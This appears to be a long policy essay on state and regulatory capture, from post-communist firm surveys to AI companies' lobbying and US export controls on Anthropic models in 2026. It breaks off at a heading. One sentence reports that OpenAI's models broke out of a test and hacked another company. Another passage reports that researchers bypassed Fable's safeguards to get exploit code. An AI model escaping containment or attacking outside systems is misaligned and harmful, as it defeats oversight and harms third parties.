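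The questions covered the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees and court decisions, the central bank's mishandling of funds, and private contributions to parties and campaigns. The index averages, across these five items, the share of firms that said they were affected. If 30 percent of a country's firms said the sale of votes affected them, and the shares for the other four items were 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent, the country would score 20. Managers could answer without admitting wrongdoing, since the buyers might be other firms. According to Kaufmann, Russia, Ukraine and Azerbaijan scored very high.

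Hellman and his co-authors distinguished capture, in which a firm pays officials to shape the rules, from influence, in which a firm shapes the rules without paying. Large, old firms with formal ties to the state held most of the influence, which they had inherited from the communist period. New firms lacked these ties, so some paid officials, often for things a better government would have provided to everyone, such as secure property rights. They gained from this only in countries where capture was widespread. Bribes to get round existing rules brought no particular benefit.

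Kaufmann reports that in the captured countries, firms without influence grew and invested at about half the rate of competitive firms in countries that had avoided capture. He also notes that countries with more political and economic competition had less capture, but does not claim that competition was the cause.

In a survey of managers, Uzbekistan was among the less captured countries, but within a few years foreign phone companies there were paying the president's daughter for frequencies. The survey's questions were about private firms buying laws, which a ruling family has no need to do. Some Uzbek managers may also have been afraid to answer frankly.

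Kaufmann's later index, which covers 172 countries, includes capture by rulers and is not based on asking firms directly. It combines 19 measures, including corruption in parliament, the independence of the high court, vote buying, and the share of income and wealth held by the richest people. For 78 of the countries, the ranking differs from a standard corruption ranking by at least 10 percentile points. Inequality makes up about a sixth of the index, so a country with honest courts and a very rich top 1 percent will score as more captured than it would if only its courts were measured.

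### What influence costs a firm

*The Costs of Political Influence* (Desai and Olofsgård, 2011) examines what firms give politicians in return for favours, using World Bank surveys of about 8,000 firms in 40 developing countries between 2000 and 2005. Managers rated, from 0 to 4, how much influence four groups had on recent national laws: their own firm, other domestic firms, dominant firms, and people or firms with close ties to political leaders.

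About 68 percent of managers said their own firm had no influence. Managers who gave their own firm a low score also tended to give the other three groups low scores, which suggests that managers used the scale differently. The researchers therefore subtracted the average score for the other groups from the firm's own score. If a manager gave his firm 3 and the others 1, 2 and 3, the firm would score +1. Only about a tenth of firms scored above zero.

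Influential firms paid less in bribes. The average firm paid 1.8 percent of its sales, and the most influential paid about 1 percent. On government contracts, the figures were 2.5 and 0.7 percent of the contract's value. The odds that a manager called taxes or regulation a serious obstacle fell by about a fifth with each extra point of influence, and lenders asked influential firms for collateral less often. Desai and Olofsgård conclude that bribes are mainly money that officials extort from firms too weak to resist, and that connections protect firms from this extortion.

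The same firms were more likely to say they employed too many people, and they reported more of their sales to the tax office. They opened fewer new plants and product lines, and planned their investments over shorter periods. Each additional point of influence was associated with about 3 percent lower productivity.

Desai and Olofsgård explain this as a bargain in which politicians protect a firm that agrees not to lay people off. Suppose a new machine costs 20 a year and needs one worker, who is paid 40 a year. Its output sells for 100 in a good year and nothing in a bad year, and good and bad years are equally likely. An ordinary firm lays the worker off in bad years, so on average it takes in 50, spends 20 on the machine and 20 on wages, and makes 10. An influential firm has to keep the worker, so it spends 40 on wages and loses 10 on average. Even if cheap credit cut the cost of the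 machine to 15, it would still lose 5, so it does not invest.

But the cause could also run the other way. A struggling firm may look for political friends, and politicians may take an interest in a firm because it already has a big payroll. Desai and Olofsgård therefore estimated each firm's influence from the average in its industry and country, which one firm's troubles should hardly affect. Almost all the results pointed in the same direction as before, but almost all lost their statistical significance. They attribute this to the cruder measure, which is plausible. Even so, the evidence that influence makes firms inefficient is weaker than the evidence that the two occur together.

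Many firms also left sensitive questions blank. To encourage honest answers, the surveyors had asked what "a typical firm like yours" paid in bribes. The researchers gave extra weight to firms that resembled the ones that did not answer, which helps correct for missing answers but not for false ones. Only about 2,600 firms supplied enough figures to estimate productivity.

Newer data of this kind are scarce. The World Bank dropped the questions on influence from its core survey after 2005. The World Economic Forum had asked about state capture in more than a hundred countries, but Kaufmann writes that it dropped those questions when it shortened its survey.

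### Counting permits and comparing phone rules

Researchers can avoid relying on opinions by comparing the rules themselves. Djankov and colleagues compared what the law in 85 countries required of a standard new firm in 1999. An entrepreneur had to complete 2 procedures in Canada and 21 in the Dominican Republic. The official cost ranged from under 0.5 percent of average annual income in the United States to more than four times that income in the Dominican Republic.

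Djankov and colleagues found that countries requiring more permits to start a business did not have better results, such as less water pollution or fewer deaths from accidental poisoning, as we would expect if the permits protected the public. Countries with heavier regulation tended to have more corruption and larger unofficial economies, and more democratic governments regulated entry less.

The count of procedures describes the law on paper. The economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett later compared legal requirements with firms' reported experience. Firms in the same country reported very different waits for the same permit, and many got it much faster than the official procedure implied. Where officials let some firms through quickly, a long list of procedures may mainly burden firms without connections.

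Faccio and Zingales (2018), in *Political Determinants of Competition in the Mobile Telecommunication Industry*, compared the mobile industry across 148 countries. They used data from the United Nations telecommunications agency to score how much each country's telecom rules favoured competition. Countries gained points, for example, for letting customers keep their number when they changed company and for admitting foreign operators. To measure political connections, they searched the biographies of 6,121 directors and senior staff at 410 mobile operators for people who had been heads of state, ministers or members of parliament, or had worked for one.

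Countries whose operators had more of these connected people had rules less favourable to competition. A one standard deviation increase in connections went with a score a quarter of a standard deviation lower. Where customers could keep their number when they switched operators, a monthly plan with one gigabyte of data cost about $10 less. Countries with more competitive rules did not have worse service or less investment, although operators often warn of both.

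The raw difference in connections is small. In the countries with the least competitive rules, 5.35 percent of the operators' senior people had political experience, compared with 4.76 percent in those with the most competitive rules. The 2018 study measured connections only once, in 2015, so operators might have hired politicians to help them deal with rules that were already restrictive. In the version published in 2022, Faccio and Zingales report that the link between connections and less competitive rules remains after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for corruption. This rules out the possibility that the link exists only because badly governed countries have both more connections and worse rules, but operators could still be reacting to changes in the rules.

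Connections and corruption were almost unrelated across countries in the 2018 data, so a government that punishes bribery may still have telecom rules that favor the operators.

### Favours where property is insecure

Some countries with a great deal of favouritism grew quickly, which is puzzling if favouritism does this much harm. Haber explains this by arguing that a ruler who cannot credibly promise to respect everyone's property can still credibly promise to respect the property of a few. *The Political Economy of Middle Income*, a preliminary draft by Acharya, Haber and Lee (2024), turns this into a model with a ruler and two firms, one more productive than the other. The ruler decides which firms get a licence.

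Suppose that people working for themselves earn anything from 0 to 100, spread evenly. A worker produces 80 at the stronger firm and 60 at the weaker one. A firm with no rival pays low wages and hires few people. If both firms have licences, the weaker one bids wages up to 60, and the stronger one pays that and takes all the workers. The model's formulas then give:

| Who has a licence | Wage | Share of people employed by a firm | Average output per person | Firm's profit per person in the country |
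|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | – | 0% | 50 | 0 |
| Weaker firm only | 30 | 30% | 63.5 | 9 |
| Stronger firm only | 40 | 40% | 74 | 16 |
| Both firms | 60 | 60% | 80 | 12 |

In this example, licensing one favoured firm takes the country most of the way from the worst outcome to the best. Even licensing the weaker firm, perhaps chosen for its family ties, is better than licensing none.

The arrangement survives only if the ruler and the firm trust each other, because the ruler can tax away everything and the firm can help his opponents overthrow him. If the tax is too high, the firm does better by backing the opposition, and if it is too low, the ruler is tempted to seize everything. A tax in between can satisfy both, provided they care enough about the future. A ruler who expects to be gone in a year has little to lose by seizing the firm, so no firm gets a licence or invests.

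If both sides are more patient, competition also becomes possible. But wherever it is possible, the ruler can instead protect the stronger firm, and he earns more that way because there is more profit to tax. The model therefore gives no reason to expect favouritism to disappear as a country gets richer. Acharya and colleagues note that, of 86 countries that were poor in 1951, 47 had reached middle income by 2010 and only South Korea and Taiwan had become rich.

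The main example compares Suharto's Indonesia with Madagascar, where Didier Ratsiraka's government nationalised banks, insurers and trading companies and protected nobody's property. Between 1970 and 1997, income per person rose from $79 to $1,054 in Indonesia and from $167 to $288 in Madagascar.

The comparison somewhat overstates Indonesia's success. The figures appear not to be adjusted for inflation, and American prices roughly quadrupled over the period, so Indonesia's real gain was closer to threefold, while Madagascar became poorer. Indonesia also exported oil when prices rose in the 1970s, and 1997 was the last year before the currency collapse cut its income in dollars by more than half. Even so, Indonesia did far better than Madagascar, and Indonesian poverty fell greatly under Suharto.

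A more basic objection is that the model compares favouritism with having no property rights at all, without showing that these were Indonesia's only options. It also treats each firm's productivity as fixed, so protection from rivals cannot make a firm less productive. The evidence from Egypt, and from Desai and Olofsgård's survey, suggests that protected firms invest less.

### South Korea and the Philippines

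South Korea had a great deal of corruption while its economy was growing fast. Courts later ordered former presidents Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo to each repay more than 200 billion won they had taken from businesses. The Philippines was richer than South Korea in 1960, but by the 1990s South Korea was several times richer.

In a 2002 book on South Korea and the Philippines, the political scientist David Kang argued that the two countries differed much more in the balance of power between government and business than in honesty. Under President Park Chung-hee, who ruled from 1961 to 1979, South Korea had a united government and a few large business groups. The groups depended on credit from state-controlled banks, and Park depended on the groups for growth and political money. Kang called them "mutual hostages" because each side could hurt the other, so neither took too much. The two sides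 also knew each other well, so they could make deals quickly and see whether the other kept its word.

In the Philippines, either business or the state was usually too strong. Before 1972 a few rich families faced a weak and divided government and took what they wanted from it. Then President Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law, broke the power of some of those families, and handed industries such as sugar and coconuts to his friends, and business could no longer restrain him. Kang's theory also predicts trouble if the balance in South Korea shifts, and after the country became democratic in 1987 the business groups became the stronger side. In January 1997 the steelmaker Hanbo collapsed under billions of dollars of debt, and a bribery scandal over its loans followed.

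The argument depends on a balance that nobody designed and that a government would find hard to copy. Two countries are also too few to separate the effect of this balance from that of their other differences. South Korea had carried out a land reform that the Philippines had not, received a great deal of American aid, and faced an armed enemy in the north, which gave its rulers a strong reason to industrialize. The balance was also not good for everyone, since Park's government suppressed trade unions and jailed opponents.

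### Rents with a deadline

Mushtaq Khan, an economist who edited *Rents, Rent-Seeking and Economic Development* (2000) with Jomo K. S., starts from the idea that rents have different effects. A monopoly for the president's son only moves money to him, but a temporary subsidy can pay for learning. A new steel mill in a poor country will lose money until its managers and workers know how to run it, and private lenders may not wait that long.

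Suppose a tonne of steel sells for 100 on the world market but costs a new mill 120 to make, and the state pays the difference. With hard work, the mill could cut its cost to 95 in five years. If the subsidy lasts as long as the gap does, lower costs only reduce the subsidy, so the owner gains little by cutting them. If the subsidy ends after five years regardless, the owner has to cut costs or close. But if he can keep the subsidy of 20 by paying a politician 5, he will do that instead.

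Khan therefore focuses on whether the state can take a rent away from a firm that fails. He argues that Park's government could, because failing firms had no political faction to protect them. South Asian governments offered similar help, but owners there could share their gains with factions strong enough to keep the subsidies in place. Many of India's licensed firms had this kind of protection with no time limit.

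Exports made it easier for South Korea's government to see which firms were failing. President Park Chung-hee held regular meetings to review export figures, and firms that sold well abroad got cheaper credit. Foreign buyers had no reason to favor a firm because its owner was a friend of the president. A firm could sell at a loss abroad and recover the money by charging more at home, where trade barriers limited competition, but export sales were still much harder to fake than a report to a ministry. Export sales can't be used to judge firms that sell only at home, such as phone companies.

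A government that can withdraw favours can also use that power to extort. In 1985 Chun's government had the banks cut off Kukje, one of South Korea's largest business groups, and broke it up. Many Koreans believed this was because its chairman had given too little to the president's causes, and in 1993 the Constitutional Court ruled the break-up unconstitutional. Khan's condition is also easier to apply in hindsight. Observers infer from South Korea's growth that it disciplined its firms, but a fair test would measure discipline separately from growth. Desai and Olofsgård's results suggest that favours usually come without discipline. They don't refute Khan, because they average over 40 countries and probably include few governments that set deadlines and kept to them.

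### Rival cities in China

*Special Deals with Chinese Characteristics* (2019), by Chong-En Bai, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song, argues that favours to particular firms were a main source of China's growth. China's formal rules were a serious obstacle to private business. Local officials helped chosen firms get past them by finding land and obtaining permits, and sometimes blocked the firms' competitors. The officials gained money or promotion when the firms succeeded.

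In most countries, officials who favour chosen firms would create a few protected monopolies. In China, many city governments favoured firms at the same time, so a firm that one mayor turned away could look for another, and a monopoly in one city had to compete elsewhere with firms that other cities backed. The carmaker Chery grew this way in the city of Wuhu, whose government backed it before it had national permission to make cars. This resembles Shleifer and Vishny's case in which several offices can issue the same permit and so compete by asking for smaller bribes.

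The mechanism depends on local governments with real power, officials who gain from growth, and a national market that no city can close off. It works less well for firms that cannot move and for small firms that no mayor has reason to notice. The same three economists had earlier argued that, after China's large 2009 stimulus programme, local governments used new borrowing to steer capital to favoured firms and probably made the economy less efficient. Easy credit had weakened the pressure to choose firms that would succeed.

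Competition between cities also doesn't help people who are neither owners nor customers. A mayor competing for factories has reason to issue their permits quickly and overlook their smoke, just as China's provincial governments had reason to be lenient with their own coal mines and drug factories.

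## Studies of company influence on AI policy

Governments compete for AI companies much as Chinese cities compete for factories. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that German authorities have discussed withdrawing laws to keep the country attractive to technology firms. It is harder to establish whether AI companies have captured any government. The direct evidence is mainly interviews, news reports and the comments that companies and others send to regulators. All of it is weaker than the tax records from Tunisia or the experiments in Gujarat.

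### What the experts saw

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Two of the experts were current or former congressional staff. The others worked at universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most at the time.

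| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer officials towards some problems and remedies and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials in private, at dinners and at briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund researchers or supply the computing power they need |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models or release only flattering ones |
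| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for content and host events with news outlets |

Companies often tried to set the agenda by telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China. They also published voluntary safety policies, which some experts thought would become the template for any law. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details because they have better data, and compared debating them to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

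The same staffer said that a company does not need to pay academics to change their minds, because it can support academics who already agree with it. India's drug companies benefited in the same way when they chose which specialists would write to the regulator.

Only four experts named donations and gifts as an important channel of influence. Several mentioned officials who moved to industry, and two independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. He criticized technology companies while in office, but later took a stake in the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would exempt it from parts of the European Union's AI Act.

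Most of the experts worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none, which Moss and Carpenter call corrosive capture. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers were not seeking protection because they had yet to make money from their products. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reported two profitable quarters in a row by September 2026. The other expert said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. That argument still applies to newcomers building frontier models, but not to small firms that adapt existing ones.

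Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy. The interviews are good evidence of which channels of influence insiders noticed in early 2024, but they cannot show how much any channel changed a law. The researchers did not choose the experts at random, and a list of possible answers may have shaped what some of them said. Experts are also more likely to know about public campaigns than private threats.

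### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in 100 news articles. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, bribery, "playing victim" and disregard of existing laws, and chose the articles in two ways:

1. They drew 25 at random from 100 articles that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum.
2. They searched Google News for coverage of AI policy around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025, kept only Reuters stories with relevant titles, and sampled 75 of them.

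Two members of the team read each article separately and marked every mechanism they saw. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for 44, and none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final list, dropping any case where one reader still thought the evidence too thin. The list contained 249 instances of capture mechanisms, with at least one in all but 11 articles.

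The total depends heavily on how the team chose the articles. Forum articles averaged 3.2 instances each and Reuters articles 2.3. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones. Researchers who worry about capture naturally share stories about lobbying. The Reuters sample is better, but the team kept only stories whose titles contained words such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" or "regulat", which favours stories about companies in conflict with governments.

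The standard for counting an instance is also much lower than the standard for showing capture. If Reuters reports that a company broke copyright law or exaggerated what its product can do, the article counts, even if no official changed a rule as a result. Carpenter and Moss would require evidence that a policy departed from the public interest and that the industry caused the departure. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so their conclusion that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency rests on other grounds. They also did not code articles about any other industry, so they have no baseline for judging whether 2.3 instances per article is high.

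The study is more useful as a record of arguments. Claims that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 percent of the articles, and complaints about red tape in 15 percent. Eight articles both showed officials adopting the industry's framing and contained an argument about competitiveness, which supports what the experts told Wei and colleagues about agenda-setting. Calls for rules that would keep out rivals were not among the common arguments, but the sample ends in March 2025, before the largest companies' campaign for legislation in 2026.

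### Who gives regulators evidence

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before making it final. Some people fear that companies use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that only the companies understand. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from 10 federal agencies. The researchers collected 13,698 comments, removed short ones and duplicates, and used language models to find every source cited in the remaining 2,664.

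Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate that businesses did, so companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

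About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but other organisations cited their own work about as often. Thirty-eight organisations, including ten businesses and 13 civil society groups, produced 55 percent of all self-citations. Of the papers businesses cited from their own research, 64 percent had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38 percent for universities.

These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators through public comments. Only one of the experts interviewed in 2024 had raised this idea. But the number of citations is a crude measure of evidence. A company can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and Tran and colleagues counted only the first file in each submission, so they missed technical reports that a company attached separately. They call civil society groups "honest brokers" because these groups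 cite many kinds of sources, but those sources can all support one side. Public comments also don't record what companies tell regulators in private meetings.

Nobody yet knows what effect the comments had. Tran and colleagues did not measure it, and many of the proposals have not led to a rule. Research on other subjects is mixed. Some studies find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Another study examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may mention comments mainly to protect a rule in court.

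### Lobbyists and campaign money

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them, according to a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen that Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels, 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023 were with industry. These figures show who had access to officials but not what they asked for.

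Election spending has since grown much larger. Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. They also describe gifts of $1 million each from Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple as campaign contributions, but this money went to Trump's inauguration. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg pledged tens of millions of dollars to new super PACs that promote policies friendly to the industry. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

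Campaign money is weak evidence of capture because donors have many interests. Musk's companies, for example, also build cars and rockets. Donors may also never spend what they pledge. But the stated aim of the 2025 committees was to influence AI policy, and the threat of spending against a candidate may influence lawmakers even if the committees spend nothing. One of the experts interviewed in 2024 said many elected officials interpreted an earlier announcement by Andreessen Horowitz as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

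### Rules that keep rivals out

Critics accuse AI companies of seeking regulation to protect themselves from competitors. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument against proposals by OpenAI and others to require licences for developers of the most powerful models. They argued that training costs were falling so quickly that governments could enforce licensing only with extreme surveillance, and would gain a few years at most. They also argued that a handful of licensed companies would control the best models and could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. Both objections can hold, because a licence that malicious developers ignore can still keep out competitors who obey the law.

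David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, has repeatedly made the accusation against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In August 2026 he said that an AI regulator would be like the office that issues American driving licences, with long queues of models, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. In late November he added that testing and auditing are fixed costs that large companies can absorb but makers of small custom models cannot.

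Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, would pay about 0.015 percent of its revenue, and a start-up with revenue of $20 million would pay half. In a post defending Anthropic's proposals, Amodei said that they exempt small companies. His example was SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported, which he said exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. The start-up would then pay nothing, but a company with revenue of $600 million would pay 1.7 percent, about a hundred times Anthropic's share. Such exemptions therefore protect start-ups but not the mid-sized companies most likely to become serious rivals.

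Others object to who is writing the rules. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business does not need to capture these regulations because it created them. In the terms used for the former Soviet bloc, this is influence over the laws themselves. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

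### Rules that let companies escape the law

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout writes that AI companies have asked for a special federal regulator, a ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, and immunity from the antitrust law that forbids competitors to collude. Each request would replace a law that already binds them. She suggests that the companies make these requests because they inherited a belief that technology deserves its own rules, understand law poorly, and have a great deal of money at stake, since "new regulatory regimes are far easier to control than old ones".

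Teachout would rather strengthen lawsuits, state attorneys general and protection for whistleblowers, and then add safety laws. If many people can enforce the law, a company that captures one federal agency still has to deal with the other enforcers. This is a good defence against capture but a less certain one against disaster, because courts can award damages only after the harm is done, and the damages may exceed what the company can pay.

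Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, also prefers general law, such as the rules on fraud and negligence, but because he expects laws written for a particular technology to entrench the largest companies, as Sacks worries they will. He thinks new laws of that kind are rarely necessary.

Large companies can both weaken regulation and use it to burden competitors. For example, a mild federal law that overrode stricter state laws would relieve the largest companies of their heaviest duties while giving challengers new paperwork. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend more.

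In October 2026 Anthropic offered lawmakers a draft bill under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quotes these terms from Politico and calls the bill remarkably self-serving because it is too weak. A threshold that high would seldom keep a rival out of the market, so the draft fits Teachout's accusation better than Sacks's.

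### The companies' reasons

Amodei wants a law mainly because voluntary promises bind only the companies that make them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, and that AI now surpasses people in one field after another. He proposes five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on using AI to build better AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. He rejects a complete halt because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

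In a memo published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for companies to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. They warned that even a perfectly designed system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

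Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, Congress had passed no law. This outcome is consistent with either accusation, because the companies could have sought protection from rivals and failed, or sought to avoid regulation and succeeded.

### How to tell concern from self-interest

A company's sincerity does not determine whether the rules it proposes are good. Motives still matter because officials depend on what companies tell them about risk. Amodei was working on AI safety in 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic, which is good evidence that his concern is genuine but not that Anthropic's proposals are well designed.

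A company's willingness to accept losses its competitors don't share is better evidence of its sincerity than its essays. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test and hacked another company. However, restraint can also benefit a company. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so the company recovers some of what it gives up. The media scholar Dave Karpf notes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's planned IPO.

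The text of a proposal shows which companies it would burden. Amodei has suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. If the leading company is four months ahead of its closest rival, a 90-day pause would preserve that lead if it applied to both companies, but cut it to about one month if only the most advanced model triggered it. Amodei says he prefers rules that slow the best models without constraining those catching up. If Anthropic's lobbyists support such rules in private, and keep supporting them when Anthropic is ahead, it will be hard to accuse the company of trying to shut out rivals. Wei and colleagues warn that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

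Researchers could also use share prices, repeating Fisman's method with news about AI bills in place of rumours about Suharto's health. If a listed AI company's shares rose relative to its competitors' whenever a strict law became more likely, that would suggest investors expected the law to help it compete. The rise could also mean that investors expected fewer accidents, so the test would work best by comparing bills that cover different sets of companies. It would be harder to run because many challengers have no listed shares.

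Political spending may be the simplest thing to check. Brockman signed the November memo asking for limits on AI a little over a year after he backed a committee that promotes industry-friendly policies. He may have changed his mind, since models improved a great deal in that time. If so, either the committee should stop opposing candidates who support the limits he now asks for, or he should stop funding it.

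## Government permission for AI models and chips

While companies and their critics argued over what Congress should pass, the US executive branch began deciding who could use new AI models. In June 2026 it made one developer cut off its foreign users and asked another to hold back a release. By August it had written a process for reviewing later models, and it has kept that process secret.

### The order of 2 June

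In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. The White House began drafting an order on AI security, and disagreement over how strict it should be delayed the order for weeks. President Trump signed it on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up two things:

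- **A classified test of hacking ability.** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models". Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".
- **A voluntary framework.** Developers may ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners". They may also help the government choose those partners.

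Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials can still use powers they hold under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA's decision cannot appeal it under the order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order never defines a covered frontier model and provides no new money. It also leaves a gap if a major developer declines to take part.

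### Fable and Mythos go offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its security partners. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either one. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

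Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites press reports that a US company took its concerns to senior officials. Amazon sells its own AI models, but it is also a large investor in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a suspension.

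The government feared that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a copy of the letter that Reuters obtained (Kim 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*).

Anthropic answered that the bypass exposed nothing special. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, cutting off Fable kept little from Chinese intelligence. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but anyone with access to the other models could repeat the test. The government's case is stronger for Mythos, which Anthropic says finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. However, only a small group of partners had access to that model.

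The legal basis was new. Commerce had written controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but it had never treated a model itself as a controlled item. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely in the cloud was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the export laws, which suggests that those laws did not already cover it. One of the two legal grounds in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, yet the licence requirement applied to foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown nonetheless accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave the government a factual basis for seeing a risk.

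A company in this position has few ways to appeal. Congress exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency in court. The company can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, sued partly on the first ground. The government lifted the controls soon afterwards, so a court may never decide the question.

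### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, and Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested it. The filter blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests. Lutnick wrote on X that his department and the company had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the blog of Paubox, an email security company.

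Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to future models and advance copies of its threat reports, assign staff to the government's research priorities, and set aside a "significant compute allocation" for government testing. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and Anthropic does not describe any of it as a condition for lifting the controls.

The free computing time could have been worth offering even if it was not a condition. Suppose a model brings in $20 million a day, and $50 million of free computing time would persuade officials to end a suspension three days sooner. The developer gains $10 million by offering it, even if no official asks for it and the testing makes nobody safer. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but said it showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

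### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the action against Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In late June, two White House offices asked the company to release it only to government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

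OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The company agreed to the arrangement but said it should not become the "long-term default".

CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model, and the general release followed two days later. A White House official objected to that description in a statement quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies."

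This describes the law correctly for GPT-5.6, since no statute made OpenAI wait, but not for Fable, which foreigners could not legally use without a licence. OpenAI had also recently seen what the government could do to a developer whose model worried officials. But fear cannot fully explain why OpenAI waited, because it was already working with officials before 12 June.

### The framework

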